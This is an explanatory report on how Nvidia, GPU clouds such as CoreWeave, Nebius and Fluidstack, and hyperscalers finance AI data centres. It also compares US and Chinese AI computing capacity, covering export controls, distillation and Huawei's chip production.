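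| Tie | Amount | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave shares | $100 million, $250 million and $2 billion | 2023, March 2025 and January 2026 |
| Nebius shares and rights to shares | $25 million and $2 billion | December 2024 and March 2026 |
| Promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity | initially $6.3 billion | September 2025 to April 2032 |
| Agreements to rent cloud capacity | $29 billion outstanding | July 2026 |
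| Guarantees of GPU clouds' data centre leases | up to $3.5 billion | July 2026 |
| Guarantee for OpenAI's data centre site in Ohio | up to $105 billion | August 2026 |

Nvidia's shareholdings in GPU clouds have had mixed results. In January it paid CoreWeave $2 billion for shares at $87.20 each, and by early December it had a paper loss of about 45% on them. CoreWeave could still spend the full $2 billion despite the fall in its share price.

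CoreWeave disclosed in a September 2025 filing that Nvidia has promised to pay, until April 2032, for any capacity in certain data centres that CoreWeave's customers don't use. Even while CoreWeave's clusters are full and Nvidia pays nothing, the promise makes it safer for CoreWeave to build before it has found a customer and for others to lend to it.

Nvidia also rents chips that it has already sold. It uses them for its own research, including training its Nemotron language models, and for cloud services it offers to others. The Information reported in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to pay Lambda $1.5 billion to use 18,000 Nvidia chips. The financial research firm Hudson Labs puts Nvidia's commitments to cloud providers at $29 billion in July 2026, up from $13.7 billion a year earlier. Not all of these commitments are to GPU clouds, and they now include a new kind of arrangement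 in which Nvidia shares a GPU cloud's revenue.

Kress explained this arrangement on the August call. Before financing a data centre, lenders usually want the GPU cloud to rent all of it to one customer for many years. Nvidia instead makes a take-or-pay commitment for part of the capacity, which guarantees the GPU cloud a minimum revenue. In return, Nvidia gets a share of any revenue above that minimum. Suppose Nvidia guarantees a site $400 million a year and its share is 20%. If the site earns $1 billion, Nvidia collects $120 million. If customers pay only $300 million, Nvidia pays the remaining $100 million. Kress told analysts that Nvidia gets "paid twice", first for the hardware and then from the rent. She also stressed that Nvidia isn't making loans and that independent lenders assess each deal.

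Nvidia's lease guarantees cover certain GPU clouds' obligations for land, power and buildings if they default, according to Kress, as quoted by Jon Peddie Research. In August Nvidia gave similar support to a site in Ohio that SoftBank-backed SB Energy is developing for OpenAI. The leases run for 20 years, and the site will host almost only Nvidia equipment. It will have 4.25 gigawatts of capacity. Nvidia expects to earn about $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin, so equipping the full site once would bring in about $170 billion.

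By November, the most Nvidia might have to pay under all its guarantees had risen to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio site accounts for $105 billion of that. Other guarantees make up the remaining $13 billion, up from $3.5 billion in the summer.

### One circuit of money

CoreWeave's spending in 2026 gives a rough idea of how much of its demand for chips Nvidia pays for. Huang estimated in August that a gigawatt of AI data centre now costs about $60 billion, of which Nvidia receives $40 billion. If CoreWeave's capital spending divides in the same way, the money moves as follows:

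| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia buys new CoreWeave shares | $2 billion |
| Lenders, customers and other investors supply the rest | about $36 billion |
| CoreWeave spends on servers, networks and sites | about $38 billion |
| Nvidia receives its part of that spending | about $25 billion |

Nvidia therefore provides about 8 cents of each dollar it receives from CoreWeave. The true figure could be higher, because much of CoreWeave's equipment this year is from the Blackwell generation, on which Nvidia earns less per gigawatt. It could also be lower, because CoreWeave leases many of its buildings, so more of its own spending goes on chips.

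CoreWeave's customers have to repay the other $36 billion over time, and Nvidia has invested in some of them too. OpenAI's commitments as of September 2025 equal about 17% of CoreWeave's current backlog. Nvidia supplied $30 billion, or about a quarter, of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in early 2026. Even if OpenAI paid CoreWeave entirely from that funding round, only about 4% of the backlog would be paid with Nvidia's money. Other AI labs that Nvidia has invested in would add to this figure. Meta and Jane Street pay from their own businesses, so their orders are new demand that Nvidia didn't fund.

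These percentages understate how much Nvidia's money matters. CoreWeave can use it for the part of each project that chip-backed loans don't cover. If a loan covers 70% of the equipment, $2 billion from Nvidia can support about $6.7 billion of purchases. At the split above, about $4.4 billion of that goes to Nvidia, which keeps three quarters of its revenue as gross profit, or $3.3 billion. On those assumptions, Nvidia recovers its investment from the extra sales alone and still owns the shares. But the sales are extra only if CoreWeave couldn't have raised the $2 billion elsewhere. In January it probably could have, but by November unsecured borrowing had become too expensive.

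### Whether the financing inflates demand and spreads losses

Critics of circular financing say Nvidia books sales that wouldn't exist without its own money, so investors and suppliers overestimate demand for computing power. They also say the same companies are now suppliers, shareholders, customers and guarantors of one another, so one failure would hurt all of them.

Nvidia responds to the first charge by saying that its stakes are small and that most of the compute it sells goes to financially strong customers. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter to October 2026. The $4 billion it put into CoreWeave and Nebius this year equals about three days of that revenue. Nvidia also estimated that GPU clouds were on course to add about 5 gigawatts in 2026. At its figure of $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell, that would be $125 billion of sales,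 about 30 times its share purchases in the two companies.

The reply is convincing for GPU clouds but less so for AI labs. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in the labs, and Kress expects those it supports financially to account for "roughly a quarter" of its business next year. She told analysts that the rest of its chips will go to customers that have an investment-grade rating or the backing of a company that has one.

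Much of the remaining demand depends on investors other than Nvidia. Kress estimated that venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026 and that the recipients spend about 70% of this money on compute. That comes to about $280 billion. If those investors lost confidence, many start-ups would have to cut their orders, even if their products were useful.

Payment terms are another possible warning sign. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz noticed that the money customers owed Nvidia grew 64% in the quarter to July, while revenue grew 18%. He expects Nvidia to finance more purchases by companies with weak balance sheets. Kress attributed the increase in money owed to longer payment terms for some investment-grade customers. Few GPU clouds are rated investment grade, so we can learn little about them from this increase.

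The second charge is stronger, because Nvidia's obligations to GPU clouds and labs would come due when its own business was weakest. If OpenAI could no longer raise money and stopped paying, CoreWeave would lose a large customer and might have unsold capacity, which Nvidia would have to buy. Nvidia might also have to pay rent on the Ohio site, while its shares in OpenAI and CoreWeave lost value and its chip orders fell. Kress argues that the risk is limited because another customer can use the same chips. That is true if only OpenAI gets into trouble, but in a general slump every GPU cloud would be looking for new customers at once.

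On November 26, 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank warned that stress in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to another. A year earlier, its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had noted growing links between AI firms and had forecast that outside funding, mostly debt, would pay for about half of AI investment. The Bank now expects hyperscalers alone to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

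The Bank warned of a possible crisis but judged that the UK financial system had been resilient and that market disturbances since July had spread little. Its warning covers AI financing as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from Nvidia's deals with GPU clouds. But it does weaken the argument that Nvidia's small stakes limit the danger, because a chain of loans and guarantees can pass on losses even if Nvidia has invested little in it.

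### Why Nvidia wants more buyers

Hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre sales in the quarter to July 2026. They are also its most serious competitors. Google designs chips called TPUs, Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. Each can use its own chips for part of its work and bargain with Nvidia over the chips it still buys.

Unlike hyperscalers, GPU clouds have no chips of their own to promote, and they usually buy the whole system from Nvidia, including the networking. Huang contrasts hyperscalers with companies and governments that don't want to design chips and need a complete "factory" built for them. Nvidia doesn't run a general cloud that competes with GPU clouds. It also sells through local GPU clouds in countries that would rather give land and electricity to a domestic company than to an American hyperscaler. Its sales to government-backed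 AI projects, mostly through such companies, more than tripled in a year.

Nvidia depends more on the hyperscalers than its sales figures show. Kress told analysts that part of the growth in sales to GPU clouds came from hyperscalers renting extra capacity. When Nscale buys chips for Microsoft's use, Nvidia counts the sale outside its hyperscale business, although the sale depends on Microsoft's demand. The labs that Nvidia finances are also looking for alternatives to its chips, and OpenAI has announced its own chip, Jalapeño.

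### Turning to AMD or Google

A GPU cloud that wants to rely less on Nvidia can buy GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival. TensorWave has built its business on AMD chips, and Crusoe offers them alongside Nvidia's. Google has long rented out its TPUs through its own cloud, and since 2025 it has also tried to place them in GPU clouds' data centres.

Switching away from Nvidia is difficult because most AI developers have written their programs for CUDA, its programming platform. Moving a large model to AMD or Google chips takes engineers time, and they may have to redo some of the work to make it run fast. A lab the size of OpenAI or Anthropic has the engineers to do this and can get a lower price in return. A GPU cloud that serves hundreds of smaller customers can't ask all of them to do it.

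Lenders are another obstacle. They accept Nvidia chips as security partly because many other customers could use them if the first one left. A cluster of TPUs has fewer potential customers, so a GPU cloud would probably need a long contract with a strong customer, or a guarantee from Google, to borrow on similar terms. AMD and Google have begun to offer such financial support. AMD reportedly agreed in early 2026 to back a $300 million loan to Crusoe for AMD chips and to rent the chips itself if Crusoe couldn't find customers. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI installs.

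Switching suppliers doesn't remove the physical shortage either. AMD and Google also depend on TSMC to make their most advanced chips and need the same kind of memory from the same three companies. Google is itself short of computing power and has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX.

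## Nebius and Fluidstack: other ways to pay for capacity

CoreWeave pays for most of its growth with debt. Nebius, which rents out the same kinds of Nvidia chips, has relied more on convertible notes, share sales and customers' advance payments. In 2026 it also began inviting other companies to buy the chips themselves. Fluidstack leases buildings from former bitcoin miners, who can borrow the money to build them because Google guarantees some of the rent.

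### From Yandex to Nebius

Nebius, run by Yandex co-founder Arkady Volozh, used to be Yandex's parent company. It was registered in the Netherlands and listed on Nasdaq, which suspended trading in its shares after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In July 2024 the company finished selling its Russian businesses for about $5.4 billion, partly in Yandex shares. It kept a data centre in Finland, a large team of engineers and a few smaller technology ventures. Its shares resumed trading under the Nebius name in October 2024. Unlike CoreWeave in 2023, Nebius started with more than $2 billion in cash and almost no debt.

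Nebius designs its own servers and prefers data centres that it controls. It is building its own gigawatt-scale site in Independence, Missouri, according to the Missouri Department of Economic Development's *Nebius breaks ground on gigawatt-scale AI factory in Independence*. In Vineland, New Jersey, it hired the developer DataOne to build a site to its design. Control lets Nebius fit the building to its equipment, and where it owns the site, it doesn't pay a landlord's profit margin. But it needs more money at the start and can still face data centre delays, which held it back in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026).

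Microsoft became Nebius's first very large customer in September 2025, with a contract worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion that runs to 2031. Two months later, Nebius (2025) announced a five-year contract with Meta for about $3 billion. TechInformed reported that Nebius told shareholders it could have sold Meta more if it had had the capacity. In March 2026 Meta agreed to spend $12 billion on dedicated capacity and up to $15 billion more on capacity that Nebius first offers to other customers. Meta has to buy whatever Nebius can't sell to them, much as Nvidia promised to do for CoreWeave.

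Volozh doesn't want to depend on such customers forever. He told a Morgan Stanley conference in 2026 that hyperscalers mostly rent bare metal and run their own software on it, and that Nebius uses the income to build a cloud for many smaller customers (New Project Media, *Nebius to pursue full-stack AI cloud expansion leveraging hyperscale data center contracts*). That year Nebius also bought three software companies, Tavily, Eigen AI and Clarifai, which should help it keep the smaller customers.

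### Cheap debt and customers' money

Most of Nebius's early borrowing was in convertible notes, with interest rates of roughly 1% to 3%. Investors accept low rates because they can exchange the notes for shares if the share price rises. Nebius then doesn't have to repay those notes.

This has kept its interest bill fairly low. In the third quarter of 2026, Nebius had revenue of $980.8 million, an operating profit of $50.4 million and interest expense of $112.5 million, according to the Chinese financial news report *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (金融界, 2026). Interest was 11% of revenue, about half of CoreWeave's share. Nebius also recorded a one-off cost of $49.5 million for notes that investors converted into shares, and its net loss was $37.5 million.

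Customers have supplied much of the rest. About 70% of the deals Nebius signed in the second quarter included advance payments, which covered an estimated 50% to 60% of the related capital spending, according to The Energy Mag. Nebius expected to collect more than $9 billion this way in 2026. Its operations brought in over $2 billion in cash in the second quarter, but would have brought in only about $109 million in the whole first half without advance payments. Like CoreWeave, Nebius will have to provide years of service for money it has already spent.

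Nebius has much larger plans for 2027, with expected capital spending of $40 billion to $45 billion, and aims to break even by the end of that year, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). If customers paid in advance at the second-quarter rate, and deals with and without prepayment were of similar size, prepayments would cover 35% to 42% of the spending, and Nebius would still need about $23 billion to $29 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to less than $4 billion a year, so most of the remainder would have to come from lenders or shareholders. Convertible notes are harder to sell when the share price is falling, and Nebius's shares lost almost half their value in the month to early November.

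### Partners who buy the chips

In 2026, Nebius introduced a partner model that would let it grow without raising all of this money. The company told analysts that the model addresses the industry's two constraints, capital and capacity, according to a call transcript from Stock Alarm.

The partner finds land with power, pays for the building and orders the chips. It owns these assets, runs the site and replaces broken parts. It also has to obtain any export approvals. Nebius supplies the designs and access to its suppliers, installs its cloud software and sells the capacity to its own customers, who get the same service as at a Nebius site. The likely partners are companies with money, land and good relations with their government but no experience of running a cloud.

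Nebius tells prospective partners what each side earns only after they sign a confidentiality agreement, and it hasn't published who pays for unsold capacity. Suppose Nebius keeps 20% of the rent and the partner pays all the costs. The example in the CoreWeave section had a $50,000 chip that cost its owner $19,190 a year, including the cost of capital, and earned rent for 7,884 hours. The results at two prices would be:

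| Rent per chip-hour | Nebius's share per year | Partner's profit or loss per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4.00 | $6,307 | $6,039 profit |
| $3.00 | $4,730 | $268 loss |

A 25% fall in rent cuts Nebius's income from the chip by a quarter, and Nebius still has to pay for software and sales staff from what remains. The same fall wipes out the partner's profit. The partner's break-even price is $3.04 an hour, compared with $2.43 for an owner that keeps all the rent. Joining makes sense for the partner only if Nebius can get a higher price or keep the chips busier than the partner could alone. Nebius's first auction of capacity supports its case, because Blackwell capacity sold for 15% more than the highest price it had charged before. But one auction during a shortage is weak evidence of prices in the fourth or fifth year of a chip's life, when the partner will still own the chips.

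### Google's guarantee for Fluidstack

Fluidstack started in Oxford in 2017 as a marketplace for spare computing power and now runs large clusters for AI labs. In November 2025 Anthropic chose it to build $50 billion of data centres, beginning in Texas and New York. Fluidstack was too small to borrow on that scale, and a landlord's lenders would have had little confidence in its promise to pay rent for ten years or more. Google's guarantee solved the problem in four steps:

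1. Fluidstack signs a long lease for a data centre that a former bitcoin miner has yet to build on a site with a grid connection.
2. Google promises the landlord that it will pay up to a fixed sum if Fluidstack defaults. TeraWulf, the first landlord, gave Google rights to buy about 14% of its shares in exchange, and Cipher gave it rights to about 5%.
3. A subsidiary of the landlord sells bonds to pay for construction. The bondholders' security includes the building and the lease, and Google's promise makes the lease much more valuable.
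4. Fluidstack moves in and pays rent, which the landlord's subsidiary uses to pay the bondholders.

The landlords' filings and announcements from August to December 2025 give these terms. Capacity here means power for the computers themselves, without cooling.

| Landlord and site | Capacity | Lease | Total rent | Google's guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeraWulf, Lake Mariner, New York | over 360 MW | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
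| TeraWulf and Fluidstack, Abernathy, Texas | 168 MW | 25 years | $9.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Cipher, Barber Lake, Texas | 207 MW | 10 years | $3.8 billion | $1.73 billion |
| Hut 8, River Bend, Louisiana | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | rent for the full 15 years |

At the first three sites, Google's guarantee equals the amount the landlord borrowed. TeraWulf's subsidiary sold $3.2 billion of bonds for Lake Mariner at 7.75%, the Abernathy venture sold $1.3 billion at 7.25%, and Cipher's subsidiary sold $1.73 billion, most of it at 7.125%. Google itself borrows at far lower rates. Bondholders probably wanted higher rates because Fluidstack owes no rent until the landlord finishes the building, and Google's guarantee doesn't cover construction delays. The bonds also fall due in 2030, years before the leases end, so the landlords will probably have to refinance part of the debt.

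If Fluidstack stopped paying, the bondholders would be the best protected. If it defaulted after two years at Lake Mariner, about $5.4 billion of rent would still be to come. Google's $3.2 billion would be enough to repay the bonds, if the full guarantee still applied. TeraWulf would lose the other $2.2 billion unless it found a new tenant, but it would have a powered building with little debt. In Abernathy the guarantee covers only 14% of the total rent, so the owners depend much more on Fluidstack, or a replacement, over the 25 years. Fluidstack owns part of that venture, so it would also lose money as a shareholder.

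A default might never get that far, because other companies need these buildings. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that Anthropic would buy about 400,000 of Google's TPU chips outright and that Fluidstack would install and maintain them at TeraWulf's and Cipher's sites. Anthropic would then have billions of dollars of its own equipment at those sites, and Google would want its chips in use. Either company could decide that taking over the rent was cheaper than moving out.

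The rent is small compared with the value of the computing. Fluidstack pays about $1.9 million per megawatt a year to rent Lake Mariner, whereas Nebius's newest contracts bring in $20 million to $25 million per megawatt for capacity that includes the chips. Google's guarantee therefore supports the rent, which is the cheaper part of the system, and somebody else has to pay for the chips.

### Who carries the risk

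The table compares these arrangements with CoreWeave's. It shows the usual case for each, and individual sites differ.

| | CoreWeave | Nebius's own sites | Nebius's partner sites | Fluidstack with Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner of the building | Often a landlord | Nebius or a developer | Partner | Former bitcoin miner |
| Owner of the chips | CoreWeave's subsidiaries | Nebius | Partner | Reportedly Anthropic, for its TPUs |
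| Who guarantees payment | Customers, through take-or-pay contracts; the parent backs most chip loans | Customers, through long contracts and advance payments | No published guarantee | Google, usually up to a fixed sum |
| If rental prices fall | Income drops as contracts end, while debt remains | Same, with less interest to pay | Partner loses most; Nebius's share shrinks | Rent stays the same; the chips' owner loses value |

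### Why hyperscalers rent

Microsoft can build its own data centres, but not as quickly as it wants. When its cloud ran short of GPUs in 2023, it signed a multibillion-dollar deal with CoreWeave to fill the gap (Activant Capital, *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute*, 2026). Hyperscalers now mainly want sites with power, since a former mine that already has a grid connection can save them several years. They lose that advantage if the power is late, and Microsoft left an Nscale project in the UK in October 2026 because of electricity delays (Patrizio, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, 2026).

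Renting only partly keeps spending off a hyperscaler's accounts, though analysts often present it as a way to do so. US accounting rules put most leases longer than a year on the balance sheet once they begin, and Microsoft includes some of them, called finance leases, in its reported capital spending. In autumn 2026 its finance chief, Amy Hood, cut the company's forecast for that spending by $5 billion because GPU clouds were late with their data centres, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). The forecast therefore almost certainly included these rentals.

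Renting capacity delays a hyperscaler's spending. Microsoft doesn't have to buy the chips, and a lease that hasn't started appears only in the notes to its accounts. Google's guarantees keep more off its balance sheet, because a guarantee isn't counted as debt while Google is unlikely to have to pay. A hyperscaler that rents also doesn't own the chips when they get old.

### Why they might not renew

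That last advantage is a danger for the GPU cloud. Microsoft has declined to renew a contract to rent AI capacity from Oracle, another large cloud company, and has been switching the capacity off in recent months. *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, cites people familiar with the decision who said the older Nvidia chips no longer met Microsoft's specifications. Oracle answered that demand for older chips was strong. It had said in September that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20% above the original price. Both accounts can be true, because a hyperscaler with new data centres of its own may have no use for chips that a smaller customer still wants. If so, the owner's loss depends on how quickly it can find that customer.

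Microsoft also turned down an option on another 700 megawatts from Nscale in Texas, though its existing contract there continues (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports*, 2026). The decision still hurts Nscale, which was preparing a $35 billion stock market listing, according to Lee (*Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty*, 2026). CNBC reported in November that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on a few GPU clouds while it builds more capacity itself. Blanco lists CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale among the suppliers under review (*Microsoft recorta neoclouds*, 2026).

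None of this ends a contract early. Nebius's contract with Microsoft runs until 2031, by which time the chips will have earned most of the revenue they are likely to earn. The more immediate risk is to sites that haven't been built yet. Nebius and its competitors are raising money for 2027 on the expectation that hyperscalers will keep signing new contracts, which Microsoft has just shown it can refuse to do.

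## Huawei's Horinger and SpaceX's Colossus 2: the argument for a US compute lead

If hyperscalers signed fewer contracts, the damage would extend beyond GPU clouds and their lenders. Many US officials and AI companies expect the same construction boom to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. They want to preserve the US compute lead, the amount by which American computing power for AI exceeds China's.

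Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, owns a data centre in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Estimating capacity from satellite images

Cottier and Bye started with Horinger's cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. One zone has very few cooling towers, so they excluded it as unlikely to hold AI chips. Four finished buildings remained, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers. Water vapour above a tower and coloured blurs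 from moving fan blades helped them work out which buildings were running.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a database entry for the site, counts three of the four buildings as open. It assumes that about 76% of the rack space is full, the rate reported for the surrounding district, and estimates that 170 megawatts are in use.

To convert megawatts into chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before it opened. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. To compare these with Nvidia's chips, they used H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its arithmetic speed relative to an H100. A 910C counts as about 0.76 and Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5. Horinger comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

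Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2 at either end of that range. The SpaceX site had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times Horinger's compute, so Horinger could have had between 3% and 12% as much. The central figure of 7% is already out of date, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the SpaceX site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents by November 27, which lowers the figure to 5.5%. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 when its fourth building opens in December 2026, and 141,000 in early 2028.

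ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that H100-equivalents compare only peak arithmetic speed, while a chip's useful output also depends on its memory, network and software. Horinger may also slightly understate the size of China's largest sites, because Cottier and Bye think two others match or narrowly exceed it. Even a comparison of each country's largest site wouldn't show how much compute each country has in total.

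### National totals

A country's compute can mean the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own or the chips they can use. The three counts can differ a lot. Nscale, a British company, is installing Nvidia chips in Texas for Microsoft. Those chips are American by location and use but British by ownership. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Chinese only by use.

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there, which implies a total of about 2 million. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million.

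American companies sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide from 2022 to 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* If three-quarters of them are in the United States, the country has seven to eight times as much compute as China.

Ownership is harder to determine because companies such as Microsoft and Google also have data centres abroad. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to the group's scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that Google alone had about 15% of the world's advanced compute in 2025.

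Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on December 2, has the best recent estimate of the compute each side can use. It compares the compute installed in the United States with everything Chinese firms can use, including chips they rent abroad, and projects that the ratio will peak at about seven to one in 2027 if Washington is lenient. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), an essay by Dan Wang for the Hoover Institution, also gives a ratio of roughly seven to one. Several of these figures probably draw on the same Epoch AI data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

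The ratio of US to Chinese compute is much higher for new chips than for installed ones. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. Some American chips do reach China, legally and illegally, which is one reason the ratio for installed chips is so much lower.

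### The argument in four steps

People who want to protect the lead reason roughly as follows:

1. More compute gives a country better AI models and lets more people use them. Anthropic argues this at length in *2028* (2026), a policy paper. Some Chinese developers agree: the head of Alibaba's Qwen models said that US labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).
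2. American companies design the best AI chips, and there aren't enough of them. Hardly anyone disputes this. David Feith, in a statement published by the Hudson Institute, puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best.
3. Denying these chips to China slows its developers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) takes this view, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy whose other half is building more compute at home. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagrees.
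4. The time gained makes AI safer or strengthens the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stresses safety and the danger of authoritarian rule. CNAS (2025), a defence think tank, stresses military and strategic advantage.

Several of these people have a commercial interest in the question. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and rents capacity at Colossus 2, and Huang wants to sell chips in China.

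### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese compute

A sevenfold lead can be expressed in time. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If American compute grows at that rate, China has today what the United States had

ln 7 / ln 3.3 = 1.63 years

ago, or about 20 months. But Wang puts Chinese labs only six to nine months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. In some fields the gap is smaller still. In September 2026 an American lab reported that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee,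 which described the case in a November 2026 report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

Efficient design explains part of the difference. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build models that need less computation for the same result, as the China scholar Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026. Anthropic replies that researchers find such savings by running experiments, which take compute, so the side with more chips should find more of them. Chinese developers have also published many of their methods, which American labs can apply on larger clusters. This is good reason to expect the US lead to last, though a lab that is behind can read about a method and skip the failed experiments that led to it.

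Chinese labs also copy stronger models through distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that distillation helps Chinese labs make up for their shortage of compute. The House report describes proxy networks and fraudulent accounts that Chinese developers used to collect the answers. Distillation can't take a lab past the model it copies, and it requires some compute, but it undermines the idea that denying chips is enough. It is unclear how many months it saves Chinese labs, and the American labs that complain about it are their competitors.

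Another explanation is that no lab has all of its country's compute. The AI Futures Project assumed a fivefold American advantage in its scenario and still put China only three to six months behind. When the group made its estimate, OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek had barely 1%. If China had 15% and put two-thirds of it into a single project, that project would have 10%, the top of OpenAI's range.

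RAND also argues that controls affect a single training run less than they affect the whole industry. A determined lab can gather enough chips to train one good model, but it may then have too few to serve customers or test many ideas for the next one. A strong Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed.

Rhodium Group's projections show how much policy could change the US compute lead. In its lenient scenario, Chinese companies can rent US compute through American hyperscalers. In its strict scenario, the United States stops smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, whose sale to China is also disputed. The last column uses the formula above to convert each ratio into time.

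| Scenario | US compute relative to China's | Equivalent in growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient, 2027 | 7 times | 20 months |
| Lenient, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 5 times | 16 months |
| Lenient, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 3 times | 11 months |
| Strict, 2027 | 12 times | 25 months |
| Strict, 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 17 times | 28 months |
| Strict, 2030, strong Chinese chip production | 5 times | 16 months |

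If growth slows before 2030, the same compute ratio will correspond to a longer lead. Chinese models currently trail by less than half of what the compute gap would suggest. If that proportion held, the strict policy would give American labs a lead of roughly 8 to 11 months in 2027. Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months by 2028. On these numbers, the government would also have to stop distillation, as Anthropic wants, for the lead to get that long.

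### How many chips Huawei can make

Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that the controls push China to make its own chips sooner. Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025, according to an Epoch AI report on Huawei's plans to 2031. Those chips will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei therefore produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, equivalent to 155,000 to 400,000 H100s.

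Huawei's main problem in 2026 is memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data very quickly. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce it in quantity. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei got the memory for its 2026 chips from several places:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
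| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The stockpile of foreign HBM will probably run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about the processors themselves. SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, could make tens of millions of them a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei. But a processor without memory can't do much AI work. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease. It estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's Chinese suppliers can provide in 2026, and expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of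 memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period, so by 2028 Huawei's weaker processors would hold it back almost as much as its lack of memory. One reason the processors are weaker is that US controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China, and SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that it has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack. This helps a customer who needs one powerful machine, but it doesn't increase China's total computing power, since each system uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's.

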